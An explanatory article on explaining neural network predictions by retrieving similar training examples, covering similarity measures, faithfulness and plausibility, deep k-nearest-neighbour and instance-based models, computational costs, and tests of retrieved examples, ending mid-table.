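# Nearest training examples as explanations of neural network predictions

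## What is claimed when a prediction is explained by similar training examples

A neural network learns to make predictions from a large set of examples. One way to explain a single prediction is to show a few of those examples that the network treats as most similar to the input. Readers only have to compare these examples with the input and the prediction, and don't need a diagram of the network or a formula.

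One example is a classifier that sorts sentences from film reviews into positive and negative. Its developers trained it on several thousand sentences, each with its correct label. Each sentence and its label make up a training example. When a user enters "The plot drags, but the acting is superb", the classifier labels it positive. Below the label, the user sees two training examples, "Slow going, yet the cast is wonderful" and "Go for the performances, not the story", both labelled positive.

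To find those two, a program has to measure similarity, and it does so on numbers. On the way from a sentence to a label, the network computes a list of numbers (a vector) at each of its layers, and the list at a given layer is the sentence's representation there. Real representations often run to hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the input has the representation (3, 4), and compare it with three training sentences:

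| Training sentence | Label | Representation | Dot product with (3, 4) | Cosine with (3, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow going, yet the cast is wonderful | positive | (4, 3) | 24 | 0.96 |
| Go for the performances, not the story | positive | (0, 5) | 20 | 0.80 |
| The plot drags and drags and drags | negative | (12, 0) | 36 | 0.60 |

The dot product multiplies the two vectors position by position and adds the results, so the top row gives 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24. The cosine divides that figure by the product of the two vectors' lengths. A vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, so (3, 4) and (4, 3) both have length 5, and the cosine is 24 / 25 = 0.96. The dot product grows with the length of the vectors, while the cosine depends only on their direction. The negative sentence has a long vector, so it is the input's nearest neighbour by the dot product but comes last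 by the cosine. Here, the choice of measure alone determines whether the user sees a sentence that supports the prediction or one that contradicts it.

The same figures are enough to make a prediction. The k-nearest-neighbour rule takes the k training examples most similar to the input and returns the label that most of them have. With the cosine, the answer is positive for k = 1 and also for k = 3, by two votes to one. With the dot product and k = 1, it is negative. The film-review classifier instead computed its label from its own trained weights, and a separate program looked up the neighbours afterwards. Such examples are post-hoc neighbours, and most of the difficulty with this form of explanation arises because they are found after the prediction is made.

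*Evaluation of Similarity-Based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the general form of the claim with an image classifier that calls a picture a cat "because similar images I saw in the past were also cat". In the paper's formal definition, a relevance measure gives a number to every pair of items, and the method returns the training example that scores highest against the input and its predicted label. The definition does not specify what "because" means.

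### From case libraries to hidden activations

Reasoning from stored cases is older than deep learning. Kolodner (1991), in *Improving Human Decision Making through Case-Based Decision Aiding*, described an early form based on psychologists' observation that people are good at using an earlier case to solve a new problem but do not always remember the right one. Computers are good at remembering, so in a case-based decision aid the machine retrieves old cases and the person uses them as guidelines for making the decision. Because the person decides, the retrieved cases do not have to explain a decision made by the machine.

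The algorithms in *Instance-Based Learning Algorithms* (Aha, Kibler and Albert, 1991) store training examples as they are instead of deriving rules or decision trees from them. A similarity function compares a new item with the stored examples, a classification function turns the similarities into a label, and a third component decides which examples to keep. The simplest version, IB1, is the nearest-neighbour rule with k = 1, applied after rescaling every attribute to the same range. These algorithms assume that similar items have similar classifications. Aha and colleagues note that this assumption fails if an algorithm must learn which whole numbers are even from their size alone, since the closest neighbours of 7 are 6 and 8. The exact reason for any IB1 prediction, right or wrong, is that the closest stored example had that label.

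Training a neural network turns the examples into weights, and the network can then predict without consulting the examples. In 1999 Caruana and colleagues proposed a method for explaining a network's predictions with training examples, which Keane and Kenny describe in their survey *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks* (2019). The network predicted whether patients with pneumonia would die. The method records the activations of the network's hidden layer (the numbers it computes between input and output) for a new patient and for every patient in the training data. The training patient whose activations are closest to the new patient's, measured by Euclidean (straight-line) distance, becomes the explanatory case. Two patients whose charts look different can therefore count as close if the network computes similar activations for both. Caruana and colleagues reported neither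 detailed results on how well the method worked nor any trial with users.

At about the same time, Shin and colleagues in South Korea developed a similar idea, but they worked with the input features rather than the hidden layer, weighting each feature by how much the network relied on it. In one scheme, they set a feature to zero, measured how much the prediction changed, and averaged the change over the training set. They then used these averages as weights in an ordinary nearest-neighbour search. Nugent and Cunningham (2005), in *A Case-Based Explanation System for Black-Box Systems*, also sought to support a black box's predictions with actual cases. Keane and Kenny report that, in related work on blood-alcohol data, Nugent and Cunningham varied the features of the input being explained, collected the network's outputs, and fitted a simple linear model to them. They used the model's coefficients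 as feature weights, so the measure of similarity could differ from one input to the next.

Keane and Kenny use the term "twin system" for a neural network paired with a case-based system that explains its predictions. They screened 1,102 search results and found 34 papers that fitted this description, covering 21 distinct systems. Of all the papers they examined, fewer than five adequately tested whether the cases made a model easier to interpret. So for twenty years, the method appealed to people largely because it seemed natural.

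### Other reasons for picking a training example

Examples can also be selected by how responsible they are for a prediction, which is easily confused with how similar they are to the input. Responsibility is usually measured as influence, which is how much the prediction would change if developers removed the example and retrained the model. A very similar example can have little influence. Suppose the film-review data contain fifty near-copies of "the acting is superb". One of them will probably be the input's nearest neighbour, but removing it would barely change the prediction, because the other forty-nine would have almost the same effect on training. Meanwhile, a single odd or mislabelled sentence that is not much like the input may have moved the boundary between positive and negative to where it now lies.

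Retraining once for every training example costs too much for most models, so researchers estimate the result. Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023), in *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, set out the best-known estimate, the influence function. Write g(z) for the gradient of the model's loss on item z, that is, how the error on that item changes as each weight changes, and H for the matrix that describes the curvature of the loss over the whole training set. The effect on the loss at a test item of giving slightly more weight to a training item is then

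−g(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(train).

This resembles a similarity score, since it is a dot product with a matrix in the middle, but it differs from nearest-neighbour search in two respects. Training items that the model fits badly get more weight, so outliers can dominate, and H⁻¹ accounts for how much the remaining data limit the effect of removing an item. The derivation also assumes a well-behaved loss at its minimum, which deep networks generally do not have, and Poché and colleagues cite work that found the estimates fragile for such networks. *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP* (2021) treats influence as arguably the most principled way to attribute a prediction to training data, then examines whether plain similarity, which takes far less computation, gives comparable rankings.

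A prototype also differs from a nearest neighbour in that it represents a class or a region of the data, and the same few prototypes are used for every input. The network in *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes* (2017) classifies a handwritten digit as a 3 because it resembles a typical 3, whatever the nearest individual 3 in the training data looks like. A counterfactual example, when it comes from the training data, is the closest item for which the model makes a different prediction. In the film-review table that would be "The plot drags and drags and drags", provided the classifier labels it negative. This example gives the user some idea of where the classifier switches from positive to negative, which two positive neighbours cannot do.

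### Faithfulness, plausibility and usefulness

Someone who shows a user the two positive sentences states, or at least implies, three things. The first is that these examples contributed to the prediction. The second is that a person would find them similar to the input in the way that matters for the label. The third is that seeing them will help the user judge whether the label is right.

The field has settled names for the claims about the model and about the reader. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing it is to people. They complain that researchers often conflate the two. Usefulness is a separate claim. Sun (2026) distinguishes all three, as faithfulness, plausibility and utility, in *Enhancing Understanding of Language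 Models with Varied Explanations*, a thesis on other forms of explanation.

Post-hoc neighbours do not literally take part in the prediction they are used to explain. They shaped the weights during training, as every other training example did, but the network did not retrieve them when it processed the input. A defender can make the weaker claim that the network computes nearly the same representation for these examples as for the input, so its later computation will be much the same for all of them. This may well be informative, but it describes how the network arranges its data, not how it reached this output.

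The literal claim can be true of a model that uses instance-based inference, meaning that it predicts by comparing the input with stored training examples. *Instance-Based Neural Dependency Parsing* (Ouchi, Suzuki and colleagues, 2021) presents such a model for grammatical analysis. It scores each candidate answer by adding up its similarities to the members of a support set, the training examples with which the model compares the input. Even here, a display of two examples shows only a small part of a very long sum. *Deep Weighted Averaging Classifiers* (2018), which presents a related design, treats all the training examples with their weights as the complete explanation and a short list of close ones as an approximation. This fits Jacovi and Goldberg's view that faithfulness comes in degrees, since any explanation short enough to read loses information. Their warning that a claim of inherent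 interpretability must be checked like any other claim also applies to these models.

An explanation can be faithful and still seem absurd to people. Hanawa and colleagues describe a classifier that sorts photographs into animals and vehicles, and that justifies labeling a cat "animal" by showing a picture of a frog. If the classifier predicts by comparison and the frog carried the most weight, showing the frog is faithful to how it made the prediction. Some viewers will accept the explanation because both creatures have eyes. Hanawa and colleagues expect others to conclude that the classifier is broken and ignore it even when it is right, since earlier studies found that people turn away from algorithms they have seen err.

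Examples that are plausible but not faithful are easier to produce. A program that matches sentences by their words alone, with no access to the network, will often find training examples that look apt, and it would find the same ones for a network with random weights. Jacovi and Goldberg consider a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a convincing explanation, and takes that explanation to be the model's actual reasoning. They suggest that if it is not, this may be the worst case of all. A subtler problem, specific to examples, is that even the right example can mislead, because it shows a similarity without identifying it. Poché and colleagues imagine two objects that are both red and round, where the viewer thinks the model matched them by colour but it actually matched them by shape.

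An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users learn to trust the nicer-looking explanations and make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works. A system that showed close paraphrases beside correct predictions and unrelated sentences beside errors would help its users just as much, without showing how the model made its predictions.

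A similar training example can also be useful without being a plausible explanation, and someone deciding whether to believe a prediction may learn more from an implausible example than from a plausible one. *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience* (2022) examines a harmless comment that a classifier had labelled toxic. Its nearest neighbours in the training data were full of swear words, and what they shared with the comment was the letter pair "ck". Because this similarity is plainly irrelevant, it exposed the error. The classifier had apparently learned to treat a fragment of several swear words as a sign of abuse.

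The search in that case covered only training examples whose label matched the prediction. This is a reasonable way to look for the source of an error, but it means that the retrieved examples' labels always match the prediction, even when it is wrong. A user therefore learns nothing by counting matching labels and has to read the examples.

Even an example that is close, apt and honestly reported may be of little help to the person who sees it. Cunningham and Nugent (2009), in *Gaining insight through Case-Based Explanation*, note that supplying the nearest neighbour has shortcomings, and argue for choosing cases by how well they serve as explanations. Suppose a model predicts that a man is over the drink-drive limit after five drinks. The nearest case might be a similar man who was over the limit after five and a half, but the first man drank less and so might still be under it. A man of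 the same build who was over the limit after four drinks is further away in the data but is much better evidence for the prediction.

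## Building a model that predicts by comparison with training examples

In its last step, an ordinary neural classifier scores each label and turns the scores into probabilities. A label's score is the dot product of the input's representation and a weight vector learned for that label. The softmax function then raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total to get the probabilities. To make training examples part of the prediction, a developer has to replace this last step with one that uses them, but can leave the rest of the network unchanged.

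### Letting neighbours vote in a trained network

The easiest replacement is the k-nearest-neighbour rule, applied to the representations of a network that has already had its usual training. Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, hold the vote at every layer of the network at once. Their method has five steps:

1. Run every training example through the network and store its representation at each layer.
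2. Run the input through the network and find, at each layer, the k training examples with the highest cosine similarity to it.
3. For each possible label, count the neighbours that have a different label, over all layers together. This count is the label's nonconformity.
4. Compute the same count for a calibration set, a few hundred labelled examples kept out of training, using their correct labels. The share of calibration examples with a count at least as high as the input's is the label's p-value.
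5. Predict the label with the highest p-value.

Suppose a film-review classifier has two layers and k = 5. Four of the input's five neighbours are positive at the first layer, and all five are positive at the second. The nonconformity is therefore 1 for "positive" and 9 for "negative". If 60 of 100 calibration sentences have a nonconformity of 1 or more, and two have a nonconformity of 9 or more, the p-values are 0.60 and 0.02, and the model predicts "positive". Papernot and McDaniel call the highest p-value the prediction's credibility, here 0.60, and define its confidence as 1 minus the second-highest p-value, here 0.98. A lower nonconformity never gives a lower p-value, so, ties aside, the model predicts the label with the most neighbours over all layers, and the calibration set affects only the credibility and confidence.

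With k = 75, the vote was about as accurate as the original networks, with 99.1% against their 99.2% on handwritten digits, 90.9% against 90.6% on photographed house numbers, and 93.6% against 93.4% on traffic signs. On unfamiliar inputs (geometrically altered images and images of classes missing from the training data), credibility was below 10%, while the original networks still gave their predictions probabilities of 20% to 50%.

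Wallace, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018), in *Interpreting Neural Networks with Nearest Neighbors*, applied the method to text. Sentences differ in length but the search needs vectors of a fixed size, so they represented each sentence by either the final state of a network that processes it word by word or the maximum of each vector component across the sentence. On five classification tasks, the vote changed accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points. On a sixth task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, accuracy was 81.0% with the vote and 81.2% without it. In their description of the method, the votes are the labels that the network predicts for the training sentences. A retrieved sentence can therefore vote for a different label from the one its annotators gave it, and a display that shows only the annotators' label would misreport that vote.

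These votes also involve too many examples to read. Wallace and colleagues took 75 neighbours from each of five layers in one of their networks, or 375 votes per prediction. In *Wrapper Boxes*, Su, Li and Lease (2023) use only five neighbours, all from the last layer before the label scores. They train a language model on the task as usual, pass the training data through it, and store the average of the vectors within each text. A new text gets the label that most of its five nearest stored texts have, using Euclidean distance and equal votes. A user can see the whole vote by reading five short texts.

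They tested this with three networks on two datasets. ToxiGen contains machine-written statements that people rated as toxic or harmless, and e-SNLI contains sentence pairs for the task of telling whether the second sentence follows from the first. The figures are accuracy in percent:

| Network | ToxiGen, original network | ToxiGen, five neighbours | e-SNLI, original network | e-SNLI, five neighbours |
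|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART-large | 80.85 | 81.59 | 90.28 | 90.39 |
| DeBERTa-large | 82.77 | 83.73 | 91.75 | 90.98 |
| Flan-T5-large | 81.38 | 81.38 | 90.85 | 90.23 |

None of the six differences in accuracy is statistically significant, but the kinds of error can change even when accuracy barely does. With DeBERTa-large, the original network caught 73.9% of the toxic statements and the vote caught 68.3%, a significant drop, though the vote also flagged fewer harmless statements. For a moderation tool, this change may matter more than the one-point gain in accuracy.

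Su and colleagues also tried two other simple classifiers on the same vectors. A decision tree applies a series of tests to the entries of the vector until it reaches a leaf, then predicts the majority label of the training examples in that leaf. A method they named L-means sorts the training data into as many clusters as there are labels and gives a new text the majority label of the nearest cluster. The tree stayed within one point of the original networks' accuracy, and L-means lost at most 2.8 points, but their full explanations are much longer. One ToxiGen cluster held 5,180 training texts, all of which helped determine its centre and label.

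The five neighbours explain the vote. Su and colleagues note that the network inside the wrapper box might have predicted something else. The explanation is also incomplete if a developer shows fewer than all five neighbours. In one of their cases, annotators had labelled as harmful a statement that government should not provide services for people who cannot help themselves. The vote classified it as benign, although the nearest training text had the label "harmful". A user who saw only that text would have seen an example that contradicted the prediction.

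Su and colleagues repeated the test with larger language models from 2023 and 2024, this time without training them on the task. On ToxiGen, a vote among neighbours in Llama 2's representations reached 82.0%, against 61.2% for Llama 2 answering from a prompt. The vote had an advantage because it used labelled training data and the prompted model did not. Using the vectors directly could make the simple classifiers much worse, so the team first trained a logistic regression (a linear classifier) on them and looked for neighbours among its output scores. Two statements are then neighbours if the regression gives them similar toxicity scores, whatever they are about. This works well for voting but poorly for finding examples that a reader would consider similar.

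When the comparison uses only one layer, the choice of layer matters. Dong, Boström and colleagues (2025), in *Obtaining Example-Based Explanations from Deep Neural Networks*, tested each of the 20 convolutional layers of an image classifier, ResNet18, separately. Their method, EBE-DNN, finds the k nearest training images by cosine similarity and gives each a weight of 1/k in a vote on the class. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the vote matched the network's accuracy at layers 16 and 19 but was much less accurate at layer 15. On handwritten digits, it was more accurate than the network at every layer except the first. On pictures of clothing, it was more accurate than the network at some layers, and the middle layers gave better results than the deepest. The value of k made little difference, and they suggest ten neighbours for CIFAR-10. A developer would have to choose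 the layer using held-out data, and may need to consider more than accuracy. In the paper's illustrations, the images most similar to the input come from layer 14, which retrieved cars with the same front and often the same colour. Some of the images retrieved at layers 19 and 20 share little with the input beyond being vehicles.

Equal votes also waste places in the explanation when several neighbours are nearly identical. *GraphNNK* (Bolević, Brajović and colleagues, 2026) gives the neighbours unequal weights instead. Its network classifies graphs, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. For each input, the method fetches the 50 nearest training graphs and chooses the non-negative weights that bring the weighted sum of their vectors closest to the input's own vector. A neighbour that adds no new direction to the others gets a weight of zero. If the 50 neighbours were near-copies of one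 film review, most would therefore get a weight of zero. The remaining weights, scaled to add up to 1, are the neighbours' shares in the prediction.

On the one dataset tested, the weighted vote raised accuracy from 77.9% to 82.7% in the best case reported, which used the training checkpoint that did best on validation data. With the final checkpoint, the vote generally did worse than the standard classifier. The recent work therefore supports the 2018 finding that a vote can match a trained network, though this depends on the layer and on when training stopped.

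### Training the network for comparison

In all these designs, the network was trained with a different last step from the one used for prediction. Training it for the comparison itself seems better, but a plain vote provides no gradient for adjusting the weights, because the vote usually stays the same when an example's representation changes slightly.

Neighbourhood component analysis, a method from 2004, replaces the vote with a smooth one in which every training example counts and near ones count most. Ye, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Nearest Neighbor for Tabular Data*, restate its formula. The probability that item i picks training example j as its neighbour is

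P(j | i) = exp(−d(i, j)²) / Σ exp(−d(i, l)²),

where exp(x) means e to the power x, d is the distance between two representations, and the sum runs over all training examples l except i. The probability of a label is the sum of P(j | i) over the examples j that have that label. During training, i has to stay out of the sum, since it lies at distance zero from itself and would mostly confirm its own label. Training then raises the probability of the correct label, which pulls examples with the same label together and pushes others apart.

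*Label-Agnostic Sequence Labeling by Copying Nearest Neighbors* (Wiseman and Stratos, 2019) presents a model that labels each word in a sentence by comparing it with labeled words in similar training sentences. The label might be the word's part of speech or whether it belongs to a person's name. The model uses BERT, a language model that gives each word a vector that depends on its context. For each sentence, it retrieves similar training sentences, 50 during training and 100 in use. To label a word, it takes the dot product of the word's vector with the vector of every word in the retrieved sentences. It exponentiates each dot product and divides by the total to give each retrieved word a weight. It then adds up the weights of the retrieved words that share a label and chooses the label with the largest sum.

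This model was slightly but consistently less accurate than BERT with an ordinary last step. It reached 97.6% on parts of speech, compared with BERT's 97.9%. On names, its F1 score was 89.9, compared with 90.8. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and combines how many of the names a model finds with how many of its finds are correct. Wiseman and Stratos recovered some of the loss with a second procedure, which builds the sentence's labels from runs of labels in the retrieved sentences. It favors longer runs by adding a fixed penalty for each run to the penalty for expected errors. With a suitable penalty, the F1 score for names rose to 90.2. On the development data, about one and a half runs per sentence were enough for high scores, so the explanation can be much shorter than one that gives a separate source for every word.

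This model's labels are in the stored sentences, not in the weights, so a developer can change the task by replacing those sentences. Wiseman and Stratos trained the model on coarse part-of-speech labels, swapped in sentences with finer labels, and got 97.0% accuracy without retraining. Ordinary BERT, which could only translate each coarse label into its most frequent fine one, reached 59.9%. A fairer baseline, giving each word its most common fine label, gets slightly less than 92%.

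*Instance-Based Learning of Span Representations* (Ouchi, Suzuki and colleagues, 2020) compares whole phrases instead of single words. The model labels every run of words in a sentence as a person, a place, another kind of name, or not a name. This avoids contradictory labels inside one name, such as "World" as part of a place and "Health Organization" as part of an organisation. The comparison model differed from the ordinary classifier only in the last step. Both scored 90.7 on ordinary names, and the comparison model scored 74.2 against the classifier's 73.8 on biomedical text where one name can contain another. Their scores remained close when Ouchi and colleagues cut the training data to an eighth.

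Training for comparison changed the nearest neighbours. For "Tom Moody", a cricketer, the ordinary classifier's representations gave one other person's name, followed by fragments such as "Billy Mayfair and Paul Goydos and", which are not names. The comparison model gave the names of five people, two of them cricketers. Its neighbours also made one of its errors easy to diagnose. The model labelled "Air France" a place, and the nearest phrases were Colombia, Scotland, Nigeria, Gaza and Romania, so it had evidently relied on the country in the airline's name.

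At test time, this model compares a phrase only with phrases from 50 training sentences. It selects those sentences with a separate, cruder measure, which averages standard word vectors that don't depend on context. A training phrase in any other sentence has no effect on the prediction, however similar it is, so "the nearest training example" means the nearest one within those 50 sentences.

The best evidence that neighbourhood models can compete outside language is Ye and colleagues' test of ModernNCA on 300 tabular datasets. ModernNCA was significantly better than CatBoost, a leading decision-tree method, on 114 datasets, worse on 105 and level on 81. It beat a plain nearest-neighbour rule on 79% of the datasets, which indicates how much the learned representation contributes. In a smaller comparison of linear versions, the smooth vote also did better than a plain vote among the nearest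 neighbours in the same learned space.

### Adding the similarities before exponentiating

Ouchi and colleagues' 2021 dependency parser differs in the order of two operations. A dependency parser analyzes the grammar of a sentence by linking each word to the word it depends on, called its head. In "The critic praised the film", the word "film" depends on "praised" as its object, and the second "the" depends on "film" as its determiner. Each link is called a dependency edge and has a label, such as obj (object) or det (determiner).

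Ouchi and colleagues train one model to find the head of each word and another to label the edge. Both represent an edge by a single vector. The network computes one vector for the dependent word and one for the head, multiplies them entry by entry, and applies a learned matrix to the result. Call the vector of a candidate edge h and that of a training edge t. The two scores are

score(head) = Σ sim(h, t), over all correct edges t in the training data,

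score(label r) = Σ sim(h, t), over the training edges t with label r,

where sim is the dot product or the cosine. A possible head scores well if linking the word to it gives an edge that resembles correct edges, and a label scores well if the edge resembles others with that label. Softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. In the neighbourhood models each similarity goes through the exponential before the addition, whereas here the addition comes first.

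A small example shows the difference. The edge to label has the vector (1, 2), and there are three training edges:

| Training edge | Label | Dot product with (1, 2) | e to that power |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | obj | 3 | 20.1 |
| (2, 1) | obj | 4 | 54.6 |
| (−1, 1) | det | 1 | 2.7 |

The parser adds the dot products, so obj scores 3 + 4 = 7 and det scores 1. The probability of obj is e⁷ / (e⁷ + e¹) = 0.998. The neighbourhood model instead adds the exponentials in the last column, which gives obj a probability of (20.1 + 54.6) / (20.1 + 54.6 + 2.7) = 0.965.

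Both orders give the same answer here, but they can disagree. Suppose the training data contained ten copies of the det edge. The parser would then give det a score of 10 and predict it with a probability of 0.953. In the neighbourhood model, the ten copies would contribute only 27.2, and obj would still be predicted with a probability of 0.733. When the addition comes first, many weak resemblances can outweigh a few strong ones. A training edge in the parser can also lower the score of its own label. An obj edge at (−2, −1) has a dot product of −4 with the input and would reduce the score of obj from 7 to 3. This cannot happen in the neighbourhood model, because powers of e are always positive. A list of the nearest examples leaves out both the weak resemblances and the negative contributions, so it explains less of the parser's decision than of the neighbourhood model's.

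What the parser gains from adding first is speed. A sum of dot products with the same vector h is the dot product of h with the sum of the other vectors:

Σ h · t = h · Σ t.

In the example, (1, 1) and (2, 1) add up to (3, 2), and (1, 2) · (3, 2) = 3 + 4 = 7, the same score as before. The sum of the training vectors does not depend on the input, so a program can compute it once and store it. It stores one vector for finding heads and one vector per label for labelling. If similarity is measured by cosine, the program first scales every training vector to length 1. Ouchi and colleagues call prediction from these stored sums the fast mode. It makes the same predictions as the explainable mode, which compares the input with each training edge, so a user can parse a whole text in fast mode and ask for examples only where a result looks wrong.

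A neighbourhood model needs the individual examples, because their sum alone does not determine its prediction. For example, the obj edges (3, 2) and (0, 0) also add up to (3, 2), so the parser gives obj the same score of 7 as with the original pair. However, the exponentials of the two edges' individual scores are e⁷ and e⁰, which add up to 1,097.6 instead of 74.7. The parser needs only the sum, which takes the place of an ordinary classifier's learned weight vector, so it is doubtful how far any single edge accounts for the parser's prediction.

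The same algebra probably explains a failure that Ouchi and colleagues report from their early trials. Their parser found only about 20% of the heads when they added the vectors of head and dependent, or joined them end to end, instead of multiplying them. With a dot product, adding splits an edge's score into one part for the dependent and another for the head. The dependent's part is the same for every candidate head, so it doesn't affect which head is chosen, and the same word would come out as the best head for every word in the sentence.

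Ouchi and colleagues compared six versions of the parser on 13 languages, from Arabic to Turkish. Each version used either learned weights or training examples in its last step, and the two could differ between training and use. The unlabelled score is the percentage of words for which the parser finds the right head, and the labelled score also requires the right label. The averages were:

| Last step in training | Last step in use | Similarity | Unlabelled score | Labelled score |
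|---|---|---|---|---|
| weights | weights | dot product | 89.0 | 85.6 |
| weights | weights | cosine | 89.0 | 85.6 |
| weights | examples | dot product | 89.0 | 85.2 |
| weights | examples | cosine | 83.0 | 79.5 |
| examples | examples | dot product | 89.3 | 85.7 |
| examples | examples | cosine | 89.0 | 85.5 |

A parser that made comparisons with examples during both training and prediction was thus as accurate as the standard one, including on unfamiliar kinds of text. After training on English questions and answers from the web, the comparison parsers found 83.6% and 83.8% of the heads in emails, newsgroups, reviews and weblogs, and the standard parsers found 83.8% and 83.7%.

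The exception is the parser that was trained in the ordinary way and switched to cosine comparison only when making predictions. Its unlabelled score fell to 83.0, and nearly half of the fall came from Russian, which dropped from 94.1 to 57.7. The other twelve languages lost between 1.7 and 6.8 points. A possible reason, based on the fast-mode formula, is that the switch replaces the learned weight vector with the sum of the training vectors. The parser then ranks candidates as before only if the two vectors point in roughly the same direction, which ordinary training does not require. The switch happened to work with the dot product, so a developer who adds comparison to a finished network has to test each combination of network and similarity measure.

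Accuracy also doesn't show how good the examples are. The last two parsers in the table have almost the same accuracy, but the one that uses the dot product finds the same few training edges as neighbours of almost every edge.

### Storage and running time

All the designs run the input through the network first. They differ in the work that follows and in what a computer has to store for it:

| Last step | Work for each prediction | Stored for predicting |
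|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | one dot product per label | one weight vector per label |
| Deep k-nearest neighbours | a neighbour search at every layer | the vectors of all training examples at every layer |
| Wrapper box with five neighbours, or EBE-DNN | one neighbour search | the vectors of all training examples at one layer |
| Neighbourhood model | an exponential for every example in the support set | the training examples or their vectors |
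| Parser, explainable mode | one similarity per training edge | the vectors of all training edges |
| Parser, fast mode | one dot product per label or candidate head | one summed vector per label, or one in all for finding heads |

The stored vectors can take up a lot of space. The e-SNLI training set has 549,361 sentence pairs. At 1,024 four-byte numbers per pair, a single layer takes about 2.25 gigabytes, which fits in an ordinary server's memory. Storing every layer is harder. Papernot and McDaniel's networks have tens of thousands of activations in their first layers, and even 10,000 activations for each of 60,000 training images take up 2.4 gigabytes per layer.

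Papernot and McDaniel find neighbours quickly with locality-sensitive hashing, which sorts vectors into bins so that similar ones tend to share a bin. The method then searches only the input's bins. This search can miss a true neighbour, which may change the prediction, but the explanation is still true because the prediction is based on the examples it found. Wallace and colleagues used an exact search, although it was slower.

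The neighbourhood models need the most computation during training, where in principle each step compares a batch of inputs with the whole training set. To reduce this, they compare each batch with a random sample instead. Ouchi and colleagues' phrase model uses 50 random sentences per batch and trains in less than a day on one graphics processor. Their parser, which uses ten random sentences per batch for finding heads and one random edge per label for labelling, takes no longer to train. Ye and colleagues found that ModernNCA also performed better when each training step used a random 30% to 50% of the training data rather than all of it. They suggest that the changing samples make training harder and the representation more robust. When making predictions, ModernNCA uses the whole training set.

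When the cosine version of the parser had only one random training sentence to compare with at test time, it found 83.7% of the heads in the unfamiliar texts, against 83.8% with all the training sentences. Using fewer examples could therefore shorten running time with little loss of accuracy, but the result also casts some doubt on the idea that particular examples matter.

Wrapper boxes and EBE-DNN need no special training, only one more pass over the training data. Su and colleagues contrast this with influence functions, whose running time they give as on the order of np² + p³ for n training examples and p weights. A modern language model has hundreds of millions of weights, so nobody can carry out that calculation without heavy approximation.

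The fast mode removes most of the computation that comparison requires at prediction time. When the parser looks for a head, it uses one stored vector in place of all 204,585 edges in its English training data. Decision trees and L-means have a similar advantage, because they predict from stored rules or cluster centres. But none of these methods can show a training example from its stored summary alone. Explaining a prediction still requires the training data, and the parser has to make all 204,585 comparisons for each edge that a user asks about.

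## Choosing a similarity measure and testing what it retrieves

Searching for nearest training examples requires choosing a vector to represent each item and a way to compare two vectors. The results for the dependency parser suggest that prediction accuracy is a poor guide to either choice. Hanawa and colleagues instead judged 14 similarity measures by the examples each one retrieved.

### Distances, angles and gradients

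Nine of the measures each pair one of three vectors with one of three comparisons. The vector is the raw input (such as the pixels of an image), the representation at the last hidden layer, or the representations at all hidden layers joined end to end. The comparison is straight-line distance, cosine similarity or the dot product. The raw-input measures don't use the network, and Hanawa and colleagues included them as a baseline.

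Distance and the dot product are linked by a simple formula. For two vectors a and b, with lengths |a| and |b|,

|a − b|² = |a|² + |b|² − 2 a · b.

In the film-review example, the long vector (12, 0) had the highest dot product with the input (3, 4). Its squared distance from the input is 25 + 144 − 72 = 97, compared with 2 for (4, 3). The long vector therefore ranks last by distance, as it does by cosine.

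The other five measures compare gradients of the model's loss. The loss on a training example grows as the model gives less probability to the correct label. Its gradient has one entry for each weight, which is the rate at which the loss changes as that weight increases. Training lowers the loss by moving each weight a small step in the direction opposite to the sign of its entry.

A step that lowers the loss on one item may raise or lower it on another. After a step of size s on a training example, the loss on the input changes by about

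−s × g(input) · g(train),

where g is the gradient for each item. With gradients (2, 1) and (1, 3), the dot product is 5, so a step of size 0.01 lowers the loss on the input by about 0.05. The dot product of the gradients thus estimates how much a little more training on one item would help with the other. Nobody knows the input's correct label when the model is in use, so the calculation uses the label that the model predicted.

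The gradient cosine compares only the directions of the two gradients. The influence function multiplies the two gradients with the inverse of the curvature matrix H between them, and the relative influence function is its cosine version. The Fisher kernel replaces H with the Fisher information matrix, which describes how sensitive the model's predicted probabilities are to changes in its weights.

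Gradients take a lot of storage and computation because each has one number per weight. MobileNetV2, one of the networks that Hanawa and colleagues tested, has 2.2 million weights. At four bytes per number, the gradients for its 5,000 training images would fill 44 gigabytes. Hanawa and colleagues left out the influence function and the Fisher kernel for this network because the matrix inverse took too long to compute. In *DualView*, Yolcu, Wiegand and colleagues (2024) had the same problem with plain gradients on a larger image network, so they used a random projection, which multiplies each gradient by a random matrix. The resulting vectors are much shorter, and their dot products are roughly the same as those of the original gradients.

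### Two tests of the retrieved examples

The identical class test requires the top retrieved example to have the label the model predicted for the input, even when that prediction is wrong. A measure that fails this test produces explanations such as "this is a cat because a similar image was a dog".

The identical subclass test requires the top retrieved example to come from the input's original class, even though the model was trained on coarser labels. Hanawa and colleagues randomly divided a dataset's original classes into two groups, A and B, and trained a model only to tell A from B. Cats and trucks might both be in A, for example. They tested only inputs that the model had put in the correct group.

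They ran the tests on six datasets: handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10), questions sorted by the kind of answer they ask for (TREC), news headlines sorted by topic (AGNews), and two tables of measurements (Vehicle and Segment). Each dataset had a logistic regression and at least one neural network, for 13 models in all. For each model, they repeated the following steps 10 times:

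1. Train the model on a random sample of the training data, from 423 vehicles to 6,000 headlines.
2. Draw 500 test items.
3. Score every training example in the sample against each test item.
4. Record the share of test items whose top-scoring example passes the test.

The average pass rates were as follows, with the class test before the slash and the subclass test after it:

| Vector | Distance | Cosine | Dot product |
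|---|---|---|---|
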